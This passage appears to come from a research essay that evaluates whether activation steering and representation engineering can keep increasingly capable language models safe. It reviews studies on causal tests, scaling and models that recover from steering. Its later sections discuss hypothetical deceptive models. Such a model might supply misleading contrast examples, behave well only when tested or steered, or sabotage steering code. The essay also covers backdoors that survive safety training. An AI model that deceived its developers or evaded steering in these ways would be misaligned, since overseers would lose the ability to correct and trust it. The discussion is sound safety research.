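Zou and colleagues borrow a distinction from neuroscience. On the Sherringtonian view, thought comes from connections between individual neurons, so explaining it means tracing those connections. On the Hopfieldian view, it comes from patterns of activity across large populations of neurons, which researchers can study without knowing how the neurons are connected. Zou and colleagues regard research on circuits as Sherringtonian and their own work as Hopfieldian.

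Zou and colleagues also think circuits are unlikely to fully explain a neural network, even in principle. Part of their evidence comes from ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers add their results to a running total, as a language model's layers do. ResNets still work surprisingly well after researchers remove entire layers, and language models have similar properties. A computation that ran along a single chain of components should break if one is removed, so they infer that successive layers refine a shared estimate.

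This doesn't rule out circuits, because a network might have backup circuits that take over when one fails. But that would also be a problem for Dung and Mai, since a method that detected one circuit could miss the others.

Both sides could accept the weaker premise that representation engineering finds a direction with a causal influence on the behaviour, but Dung and Mai's conclusion doesn't follow so easily from it. Knowing the complete circuit would mean knowing every route by which the model arrives at the behaviour, while finding a direction shows only that pushing along it changed the behaviour on the inputs tested. Pushing along it might do nothing on other inputs, or the model might have another route to the same behaviour.

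Adding a vector might also change the model's output without changing the computation behind it. A vector that only made honest-sounding words more likely would do well on many tests of honesty, but it wouldn't prevent a lie that sounds honest. So whether the argument still holds under the weaker premise depends on what kind of causal influence these directions have.

### Four kinds of test

Zou and colleagues propose four kinds of experiment for finding out what a direction does.

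| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the concept or behaviour from the activation's score | The direction accompanies it |
| Manipulation | Pushes activations along the direction | The direction can influence it |
| Termination | Removes the direction | The model needs the direction for it |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only the direction | The direction is enough to produce it |

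Suppose two numbers in an activation always rise together when a model is about to lie. If later layers use only the first number, a detector that reads the second will be perfectly accurate, but changing the second will have no effect on lying, so it passes the correlation test and fails the manipulation test. If later layers instead produce a lie whenever either number is high, raising either one causes lying, but lowering just one doesn't stop it, so each number passes the manipulation test and fails the termination test.

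A termination test can also give a false positive. Removing a direction that many features share may lower performance just by damaging the network, so the researcher should compare the result with that of removing a random direction.

Zou and colleagues used three of these tests to compare ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good an outcome is for the person concerned. They used the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2 and pairs of scenarios in which one outcome was better. For correlation, they checked how often the direction identified the better scenario. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios halfway, had the model continue each one while they pushed it up or down the direction, and used a separate model to judge which continuation was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the fall in accuracy.

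Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it. In their tests, logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier, found the direction that predicted utility most accurately, but pushing along it changed the text little or not at all. Another direction, the prompt difference, did well at prediction and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. PCA and the difference of means had an effect in all three tests (prediction, manipulation and removal), and the difference of means did best overall.

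The manipulation test was fairly easy to pass, because a vector that only made the text more cheerful would also have raised the sentiment score. The comparison did not include a recovery test, and the rest of the paper relied mainly on correlation and manipulation.

Monitoring experiments by Zou and colleagues also show that a direction can track something close to the intended behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" even when the model's answer was harmless, and their lie detector reacted when a model merely discussed what might happen if it lied. They acknowledge that the immorality detector may not reliably track intent.

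### Steering vectors against random pushes

Raj provides a much stricter manipulation test. A hard enough push in any direction will change a model's answers, so changing them is weak evidence that a steering vector has captured the behaviour. Raj compared each of the 109 distinct steering settings from the experiments on capability budgets with three sets of 20 other directions.

Directions in the first set were random but as long as the steering vector. For the second, Raj recomputed the difference of means after swapping the positive and negative labels in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. Directions in the third set were random too, but Raj scaled each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector did. The measure of disturbance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

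$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ without the push and $q_i$ its probability with the push. The divergence is zero if the push changes nothing.

The steering vectors moved the targeted behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average. The last column shows how often a steering vector did better than nearly all of its 20 competitors.

| Competing directions | Average movement | Steering vector clearly better |
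|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 points | 96% of settings |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72% |
| Random, same disturbance | under 0.5 points | 84% |

The lower figure for shuffled labels is less worrying than it looks. If every pair had the same difference, shuffling would produce either the original vector or its reverse, after Raj restored its length. Some shuffled vectors probably worked quite well and others had the opposite effect, which would leave the average near zero.

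These results rule out the explanation that any push of the same size would have had the same effect. They don't show that the model needs these directions, because Raj did not remove them. Raj also warns that a direction with a specific effect might not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

### Refusal and the circuit behind it

The best causal evidence concerns refusal. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found passes the manipulation test, because adding it makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and the termination test, because removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

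Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how such a push travels through the network. They used chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and treated each model as a graph in which attention heads and feed-forward networks pass information to each other. They estimated how far each connection after the steered layer would move the model's choice of next token towards the steered answer if it carried its steered value. They repeated this across whole answers and kept the most important connections.

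To check the resulting circuit $C$, they steered the model but held every connection outside $C$ at its unsteered value. They then calculated

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the steered next token to the unsteered one. $M$ is the fully steered model and $\varnothing$ is the unsteered one, so $F$ is the share of the steering effect that the circuit carries. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections were enough to produce 85 per cent of the effect, and the remaining connections carried almost none of it.

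Cheng and colleagues also found roughly what the circuit does. An attention head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Freezing the selection of tokens made steering only about 9 per cent less effective on average, while freezing the copied information made it 64 per cent less effective. So the steering vector mostly changes what the heads copy. In one Gemma head, a steering vector's contribution corresponded to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", even though the vector itself seemed meaningless when translated directly into words. Another head counteracted the steering by removing similar concepts.

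For refusal, Dung and Mai's premise is closer to the truth than Zou and colleagues' doubts suggest, because the vector acts through a limited part of the network. Representation engineering supplied the vector but did not detect that part, so researchers had to trace the circuit with other tools. Even the smallest sufficient circuit in Qwen had about 16,100 connections, far too many to inspect by hand.

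Cheng and colleagues also traced only the effects of steering, and only in cases where it changed the answer. This doesn't establish that an unsteered model uses the same connections when it refuses a request. They studied one behaviour, at one layer per model, and caution that some findings may be unique to refusal.

The route by which a vector changes behaviour can also differ between models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors that improve mathematical reasoning when added just before a model's last layers. At the second-to-last layer of a Qwen model, the vector acted through the feed-forward network and directly on the output, largely bypassing attention. In a Llama model, several attention heads may have contributed together, since no single head explained the effect.

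### Different directions, same effect

Arditi and colleagues described refusal as a single direction, but later work suggests it is more complicated. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) studied the geometry of multiple refusal directions. Li and colleagues tried removing the overlap with refusal from other steering vectors, but most of the vectors' side effects remained.

Cheng and colleagues compared three refusal vectors at the same layer in each of two models. One was a difference of means, and they trained the other two on example answers, each with a different objective. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more. A circuit traced with one vector also carried the effects of the other two, whereas random circuits twice as large carried less than a tenth of those effects.

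A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that later layers use only the first of two numbers in an activation. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −9) are perpendicular, because 3 × 3 + 1 × (−9) = 0, but both raise the first number by 3. They have the same effect on the behaviour, at least if we ignore the rescaling inside a real network. In general, if later layers depend only on $Ah$ for some matrix $A$, any vector $u$ with $Au = 0$ can be added without changing anything:

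$$A(h + v + u) = A(h + v)$$

Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. In one test on Llama, a vector with only 9 of its 3,072 numbers left non-zero worked nearly as well as the whole vector. The numbers that mattered also overlapped across the three vectors more than expected by chance.

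A researcher who adds a vector to cause a behaviour need not find one uniquely correct direction, but removing a behaviour is harder. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and later layers use only the first number. Projecting out (3, 0) gives (0, 1), which eliminates that number, while projecting out (3, −9) gives (2.1, 0.7), which leaves it almost unchanged. A vector can therefore work very well for causing a behaviour and be nearly useless for removing it, which may be why Zou and colleagues' prompt difference passed one test and failed the other.

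Emergent misalignment raises the same problem. Dung and Mai say in one place that internal features for "evil" personas cause it, citing Wang and colleagues (2025), and in another that it strongly correlates with such features. Their expectation that representation engineering could guard against emergent misalignment depends on the causal claim. Drake and Eberstadt's experiments support that claim only in part, because close to half of the misalignment in their larger model remained after they removed a persona direction. Either something else also caused the misalignment, or the model represented the persona along more than one direction.

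### Changing what the model computes from

Even a vector with a strong and specific effect may work by forcing the answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a test for whether a vector does this.

Suppose a model keeping a running total has written 5, and researchers change its internal value for the total to 7 without changing the text. If the model computes from the internal value, it will write 9 when told to add 2 and 10 when told to add 3. A vector that only made 9 more likely would push the model towards 9 in both cases.

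Shih and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves, so the model had to keep track of it. The researchers then edited the activation at one written state. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so they had found a value that the model used.

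They then tried function vectors, which average the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. On one version of the tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases. At most 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation they had identified as holding the state, although the edit seemed much the same judging by the model's answers.

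The last experiment used ordinary language tasks. The researchers gave a Llama model ten English-to-Spanish examples with the translations mixed up, and used steering to make it translate a new word correctly. They did the same with a Qwen model that had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. Because they also ran each prompt with its examples in the right order, they knew what the activation would naturally have been. The table shows each intervention's effect as a percentage of the effect of copying in the natural activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

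| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its working strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At its working strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it clearly did not reproduce the model's state when it has identified the task. Subtracting the vector a little later in the network removed its task-specific effect, so adding it earlier had not started a process that could continue without it.

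The effect was also more specific in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or made the answers worse. In Qwen, a random direction was much weaker than the right function vector, but a function vector for a different task worked at least as well, so random directions are not a sufficient control. In Raj's experiment, each behaviour's vector moved the other six behaviours by an average of only 0.6 to 3.6 points, depending on the layer. Raj's vectors may therefore be more specific than Qwen's function vector, although the strengths in the two experiments are not comparable.

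These experiments don't show that honesty vectors work by forcing the answer. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, changed only the last token of the prompt, and chose the settings because steering worked well there. The natural state may also be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case copying one activation would not restore it. Still, the possibility undermines the hope that an honesty direction computed from easy questions will also work on questions no human can check. If the vector only forces the answer, success on easy questions is little evidence of success on hard ones.

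### Variation between inputs

A difference of means exists for any set of contrast pairs, even if they have nothing in common. If three pairs have the differences (4, 0), (4, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is (2, 0), which pushes the third example the wrong way. Steering can therefore have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs.

Raj notes that Tan and colleagues (2024), among others, found that steering effects vary substantially between prompts, concepts and models. Braun and colleagues (2025) linked the reliability of steering to the geometry of the contrast pairs, including how clearly the positive activations separate from the negative ones.

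Raj tested the same thing by computing sycophancy vectors from questions about language technology and applying them to political questions, and vice versa. The behaviour moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and the effect was statistically clear in 9. But steering typically kept only 46.5 per cent of its effect on the new subject, among cases where it had clearly worked on the original one. Vectors for reducing or increasing hallucination did better when Raj tried them on unfamiliar questions from TruthfulQA, with a clear effect in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases.

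Ong and colleagues found a larger gap between having a vector for a behaviour and being able to control that behaviour. In each model, 15 to 20 of their 67 vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they targeted. Some might have worked at another layer, because Ong and colleagues steered all the behaviours in a model at the same one.

Ong and colleagues also tested how well the similarity between two steering vectors predicts the side effects of steering one behaviour on another. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 per cent of the variation. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not correlate positively with a vector's measured effect on refusal. Li and colleagues found a close link between the two, but they used a jailbreak and Ong and colleagues did not, so this similarity may matter mainly when a jailbreak is present.

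A low correlation between similarity and side effects means that a direction only partly describes the mechanism, because the effect of steering along it also depends on how later layers process the change. It does not mean that steering misses its target. Raj's transfer experiment also suggests that direction is an incomplete description. Vectors that pointed the same way tended to shift each other's behaviours the same way, but the rank correlation was only 0.29, and similarity did not predict the size of the shift.

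### How to tell whether a representation is stable

Dung and Mai's condition that important behaviours must be linked to stable internal representations seems to hold for some behaviours and not others. Refusal comes closest to meeting it. Sycophancy vectors lose about half their effect when the subject changes, and Ong and colleagues found no working vector for some behaviours at the layer they tried. The condition therefore needs checking for each behaviour in each model.

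A researcher can begin before steering anything. If $d_i$ is the difference between the activations in pair $i$ and $v$ is the average difference, then

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(d_i, v)$$

measures how well the pairs agree. A value well above what shuffled labels produce suggests that the pairs share something. It doesn't reveal whether they share the intended behaviour or an accident of wording, so the researcher should also compute vectors from different kinds of text.

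Zou and colleagues built three reading vectors for truthfulness, one from 50 science questions, one from five question-and-answer pairs that a model had written, and one from six sample questions. On TruthfulQA, using these vectors to pick answers in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 gave the true answer between 49.6 and 54.2 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers scored 35.9 per cent. The close agreement between vectors built from such different material is good evidence for a stable representation of truthfulness, at least for reading.

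The vectors should be compared by their effects, because comparing the vectors themselves can mislead. The three refusal vectors would have failed a cosine similarity test even though they worked through nearly the same circuit. To test whether each vector controls the behaviour, the researcher would apply it to subjects it did not come from, use vectors for other behaviours as a comparison, and look at individual answers as well as the average. Removing the direction would then show whether the model can produce the behaviour another way. If steering works only when the vector is scaled to many times the natural difference between the two kinds of activation, the vector may be forcing the answer.

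All of these checks require genuine examples of the behaviour. Refusals are easy to collect, but researchers usually get examples of deception by telling a model to lie or giving it an obvious incentive. A model that deceived its developers for reasons of its own might represent that differently from lying on request. The contrast pairs could then pass every check and yield a stable direction for prompted lying rather than for the deception researchers want to find.

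## Whether it works on more capable models

Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work on systems with "arbitrarily high performance". No experiment can show that directly, so researchers can only compare existing models to see whether steering gets weaker or more damaging as models grow. The main published comparisons cover open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Steering still affects the largest of these, but results conflict on whether it works as well on them as on smaller models, and few comparisons measure how much it reduces capability.

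### Cleaner representations in larger models

Optimism about larger models goes back to a 2023 experiment in which Zou and colleagues compared three ways of picking answers to TruthfulQA questions with the chat versions of LLaMA-2. The first, standard scoring, picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The second asks the model to rate how true each answer is, using one of seven set expressions. The third measures the model's activations along a truthfulness direction computed from six sample questions. The table shows how often each method picked the true answer.

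| Parameters | Standard scoring | Asking the model | Reading the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 58.2% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 69.8% |

The largest model did worst under standard scoring and best when Zou and colleagues read its activations. They conclude that larger models represent truth better internally, and that many of the wrong answers these models give are dishonest because they contradict what the model represents as true.

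The trend isn't smooth, since the 13-billion-parameter model scored below the 7-billion one with all three sets of examples. Reading the activations also improved less on simply asking the model at 70 billion parameters (10.6 points) than at 7 billion (26 points). These scores are for reading, and Zou and colleagues tested control only on the two smaller models, so they never tried to steer the 70-billion one, whose activations were the most informative.

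In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) tested how cleanly models separate positive from negative emotions. They gave four models short descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the last layer, the two kinds of event formed distinct clusters in models with more than 3,000 activation dimensions and overlapped in those with fewer. A linear classifier tested on emotions left out of its training data was clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions.

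This supports the idea that abstract concepts need a wide enough activation space. But the widest models in the plots had only about 7 billion parameters, so at best Teo and colleagues found a threshold that capable models passed years ago. The models also differed in family and training, so width may not be the cause.

Greater width can also make a concept look easier to separate than it is. In general, a linear classifier in $D$ dimensions can separate $D + 1$ points, whatever their labels. In 4,096 dimensions, it could separate a few hundred examples perfectly even if the labels were random. Accuracy is therefore informative only on new examples, and even then it doesn't show that steering will change the model's behaviour. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a classifier identified concepts with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, yet steering at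 the early layers had no effect. The paper's explanation is that steering works where the concept lines up with the directions the model uses to produce its output. So if classifiers identify concepts more accurately in larger models, that is weak evidence that those models are easier to steer.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering gets weaker with size. They applied contrastive activation addition to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models, using questions with one refusing and one complying answer. They steered at each layer in turn and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose to refuse. Their fitted curve for this peak effect $y$ in a model with $x$ billion parameters is

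$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

which gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost the whole decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the curve then levels off well above zero. A curve with three adjustable constants will fit almost any steady decline through three points, so its shape tells us little about larger models. Taken at face value, though, it predicts that a model with a trillion parameters would be about as steerable as the one with 70 billion.

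Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. Another possibility is that the vector added to the larger models was shorter relative to their activations. Raj used this ratio of lengths to compare models.

To deal with this, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set the push as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length:

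$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The study tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The concepts were cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions. For example, the test for Paris measured how far the Paris vector raised the log-probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo. For Paris to pass, its own vector had to raise this relative log-probability, the Tokyo vector had to lower it, and random vectors had to do neither.

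Using an unscaled vector at a fixed layer and strength made steering falsely appear to grow steadily more effective across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The same coefficient produced pushes of between 12 and 27 per cent of an activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. When Wu and colleagues scaled the push but still fixed the layer and strength by hand, the share of concepts that passed went from 50 per cent up to 88 and down to 25, which could look like a collapse in the larger models. When they chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested them on others, between 71 and 100 per cent of the concepts passed at every size.

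In that last test, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues report no significant trend, but they do not claim that size makes no difference. Over the whole range of sizes, about four and a half doublings, the interval extends from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. A large decline is therefore unlikely for these models and concepts, but a substantial improvement is still possible.

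The five largest models tested, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all responded too. The smallest effect was 4.5, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which would multiply the odds of words about Paris over words about Tokyo by about 90. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had an effect of 22.9, three times that of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Model family seems to matter more than size, though the figures are imprecise because the search over layers and strengths was coarser for these models.

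Wu and colleagues argue that unscaled vectors can create a false decline as easily as a false rise, which casts doubt on the Llama 2 result. However, they didn't repeat that experiment, and making a model mention Paris is quite different from making it refuse. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the average effect grew about 3.4 times with model size, but only from 0.011 to 0.037 in probability. The number of concepts that could be steered stopped rising between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. So one experiment shows a decline, one an increase and one no clear trend, and only the one with no clear trend used pushes of comparable size.

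### Whether larger models lose less capability

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* that larger models better resist damage from steering. They steered the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on traits such as honesty, power-seeking and openness. Steering worked up to a strength of about 2 on the smaller model and about 6 on the larger one, and the best result was about equally good on both. On realistic questions, the larger model's answers also stayed coherent under stronger steering than the smaller model's did, as graded by the unsteered 70-billion-parameter model.

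Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller one's. The same stretching would appear if a given coefficient simply had a weaker effect on the larger model. If a coefficient of 6 on the larger model is equivalent to 2 on the smaller one, the larger model doesn't tolerate steering any better. On the realistic questions, steering made no clear difference to either model's behaviour, so a developer gains little from the larger model's better coherence.

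Their MMLU results suggest the opposite. They steered both models at a strength of 2, with vectors computed from different numbers of examples. The table shows the change in score relative to the unsteered model.

| Examples used for the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
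| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The larger model did worse than the smaller one in every row, even though a strength of 2 is only a third of the way through its working range. With enough examples, the smaller model gained slightly while the larger one lost 7 per cent or more. Hao and colleagues ran this test on MMLU's development set, which has only 285 questions, so a difference of a few per cent could be noise. The gap between the models is larger than that, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that size protects against damage. Steering may affect fluency and accuracy differently, as it did in Raj's tests on smaller models.

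Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, also got better results from a smaller model. To produce examples of bad answers for training safety detectors, they steered the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 towards unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They scored the answers for the target behaviour, coherence and variety of wording, and took the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. Across 16 combinations of behaviour and steering method, the smaller model scored significantly higher in 8 and the larger one in 2.

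Besides differing in its side effects, the larger model showed less of the target behaviour. As the steering got stronger, its answers became similar to one another more quickly than the smaller model's did. They also got longer, while the smaller model's mostly got shorter. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two models. They steered both over the same range of coefficients, which may again have pushed the two models by unequal amounts.

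None of these experiments measures how much capability each model loses when steering changes its behaviour by the same amount, which is the most important measurement for the safety tax. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured whether steering reduced capability on other tasks. Hao and colleagues measured MMLU at one coefficient without matching it to a change in behaviour. Selective steering restored honesty and compassion in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and preserved most of its capability, but that experiment had no smaller Llama for comparison. Young's theory predicts that the part of the tax caused by superposition should be smaller in wider models, but nobody seems to have tested this.

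### From the tested models to the frontier

Even a clear trend with size wouldn't settle the question, because Dung and Mai's claim is about performance. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, from 2023, is less capable than many newer, much smaller models. Developers also make models more capable by training them longer or teaching them to reason at length before answering, and these experiments don't isolate the effect of either. Wu and colleagues point out that even the Qwen3 models are separate training runs rather than one model at different scales.

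Steering has worked on a commercial model as well as on open ones. In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model with them, which Ali and colleagues call a breakthrough. This result doesn't show how much performance a much stronger model would lose if a developer steered it all the time, especially on long tasks where small errors add up.

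In Wu and colleagues' tests, concrete concepts responded more strongly than abstract ones, and most of the behaviours that matter for safety are abstract. A very capable model might also rely on concepts that people don't have, and nobody could write contrast pairs for those. Zou and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by using unlabelled or model-written texts, because these don't carry the biases of human labels. But a researcher would still have to recognise what the resulting direction meant before using it.

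There is no known model size at which steering directions stop working, and results on models of up to 72 billion parameters make a sudden breakdown just above that size seem unlikely. Steering will probably have some effect on somewhat larger models of the same kind. Predicting how well it would work on a much more capable model requires assuming that the model would process steering the same way smaller models do, and the largest model in one of the 2026 experiments sometimes didn't.

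### Models that recover from steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics while asking them to explain something. In one case, they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The steering was still active, and the new answer included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

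They tested five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 38 such requests, using features from sparse autoencoders as steering vectors. They set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average, which makes the comparison between models fairer than using one coefficient for all of them. A language model then looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

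When steered, the 70-billion-parameter Llama restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers and improved in about half of those, so it recovered in 3.8 per cent of all answers. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 answers produced without steering contained a restart.

This is consistent with Ali and colleagues' suggestion that larger models drown out steering, but size may not be the reason. McKenzie and colleagues steered the largest model, a Llama, 41 per cent of the way through the network and the others 48 to 62 per cent of the way through. That left 47 later layers in the Llama that could counteract the steering, compared with 10 to 24 in the others. McKenzie and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

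The model may not need to detect the steering to restart its answer. McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model continue the beginnings of steered answers. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model, and about 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text alone is enough to make the model restart, and continued steering makes its corrections less likely to succeed.

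Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. They scored what the steered model wrote after different openings:

| Opening | Score of the continuation |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger reminder of the task than ordinary text, or from something inside the network that counteracts the steering. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero cut the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while setting random features to zero didn't reduce it.

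Developers who rely on steering have some reason not to worry about this recovery. It was rare, and the steering was irrelevant to the request, so the answers contained an obvious mistake for the model to detect. An honest answer usually contains no such mistake. But recovery may be more common than these figures suggest, because McKenzie and colleagues counted only restarts stated in the output. Simply prompting the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic also raised the recovery rate to 14.8 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards honesty or other safety behaviours, and a model that aimed to deceive would have a reason to treat an honest sentence as a mistake.

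They also cite *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a 2025 study by Lindsey at Anthropic, as evidence that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations and that this kind of ability increases with scale. A model that notices a change may still be unable to undo it. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its corrections were no more successful. Still, a model that could tell when it was being steered could behave well only at those times, and a developer's tests of the steered model wouldn't reveal how it behaved without steering. Training the change into the weights might avoid this, since there would be no separate intervention on its activations to notice, but the model might learn concealment from the training.

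### Deception that comes before the method

Dung and Mai accept the objection from early deceptive alignment. A model that was already deceptive could interfere before its developers found a useful steering vector, so it wouldn't need to resist one. If they asked it for examples of deceptive answers, it could supply unconvincing ones, and the vector would then capture something other than deception. It could also behave well in every test, so that a vector with no effect on its real aims would seem to work. If it wrote some of its developers' software, it might sabotage the steering code.

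Deception of this kind may survive other safety training as well. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately gave a model a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoor survived RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and training against attacks. This shows that a developer can't count on later training to remove what a model learned earlier, though it doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own.

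Representation engineering has an advantage over those methods because it need not rely on what the model writes. A researcher can compute a direction from fixed true and false statements that the model only reads. To spoil that direction, the model would have to change how it represents truth while reading, and it presumably needs that representation for its own work, including deceiving people effectively. It might keep a usable version somewhere the researcher doesn't look, but that is harder than giving a misleading answer. The TruthfulQA results also show that activations can contain the truth when the model's answer is false, although those false answers were common misconceptions rather than planned deception.

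A developer could also start earlier than Dung and Mai assume, since the procedure doesn't require a finished model. Wu and colleagues steered models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and their Qwen3 models had only been pre-trained. A developer could look for an honesty direction in early versions of a model, before it was capable of much deception, and check whether the direction kept its effect as training continued. The direction might well drift as the model learned, so the developer would have to recompute it. A sudden change would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model had begun to hide something or only that it had learned a better representation of the same concept.

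Researchers could test this with planted backdoors. They could give models of several sizes the same hidden behaviour, compute a direction without using the trigger, and see whether steering suppresses the behaviour when the trigger appears. If steering worked about equally well at every size, with little loss on unrelated tasks, that would support Dung and Mai's claim much better than experiments on cities and animals can.

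## Whether fast or sudden progress matters

Dung and Mai treat very high capability, rapid progress and sudden jumps as one failure mode, although a technique may be vulnerable to only one of them. For example, RLHF fails once models are capable enough, however slowly they get there, while weak-to-strong generalisation fails because of sudden jumps. For representation engineering, Dung and Mai discuss speed and jumps in only one sentence, calling them "not particularly relevant" to whether the method works.

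Suppose models rise from 50 to 100 on some scale of capability. They could take five steps of 10 over five years, five steps of 10 within five months, or a single step of 50 after five years without change. The second path is fast but gradual, while the third is sudden even though its average pace is slow. A safety method can cope with fast progress and fail when progress is sudden, or the reverse.

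### A signal from the new model itself

If $c_n$ is the capability of the $n$th model, weak-to-strong generalisation works only while

$$c_{n+1} - c_n \le g$$

where $g$ is the largest gap at which one model can usefully supervise the next. RLAIF has a similar limit when an older model gives the feedback, and Dung and Mai know of no case in which it worked with an evaluator much weaker than the model in training. One large jump can break the chain even if every earlier step went well.

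Representation engineering has no such limit because its signal comes from the new model's own activations, so no earlier system has to understand the new model's hardest answers. Contrast pairs of simple true and false statements are still as usable after a jump in capability, since the new model presumably represents the difference between them at least as well as the old one did.

But someone still has to judge whether steering worked. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models away from harmful tool calls, in which a model uses other software, for example to publish content or change a system's settings. When they used other language models to judge the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, two judges disagreed on 59 per cent of 952 responses. The measured reduction in harmful calls ranged from 12 to 39 percentage points, depending on the judge. The judges were Claude and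 Grok models from 2026, far more capable than the Llama, but after a sudden jump in capability, the judges might be weaker than the model they assess.

Searching for a direction is easier to do without a supervisor than choosing the steering strength or running the final tests. Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing on questions with known answers, but those tests can't show how the model behaves on tasks that only it can do.

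### What changes from model to model

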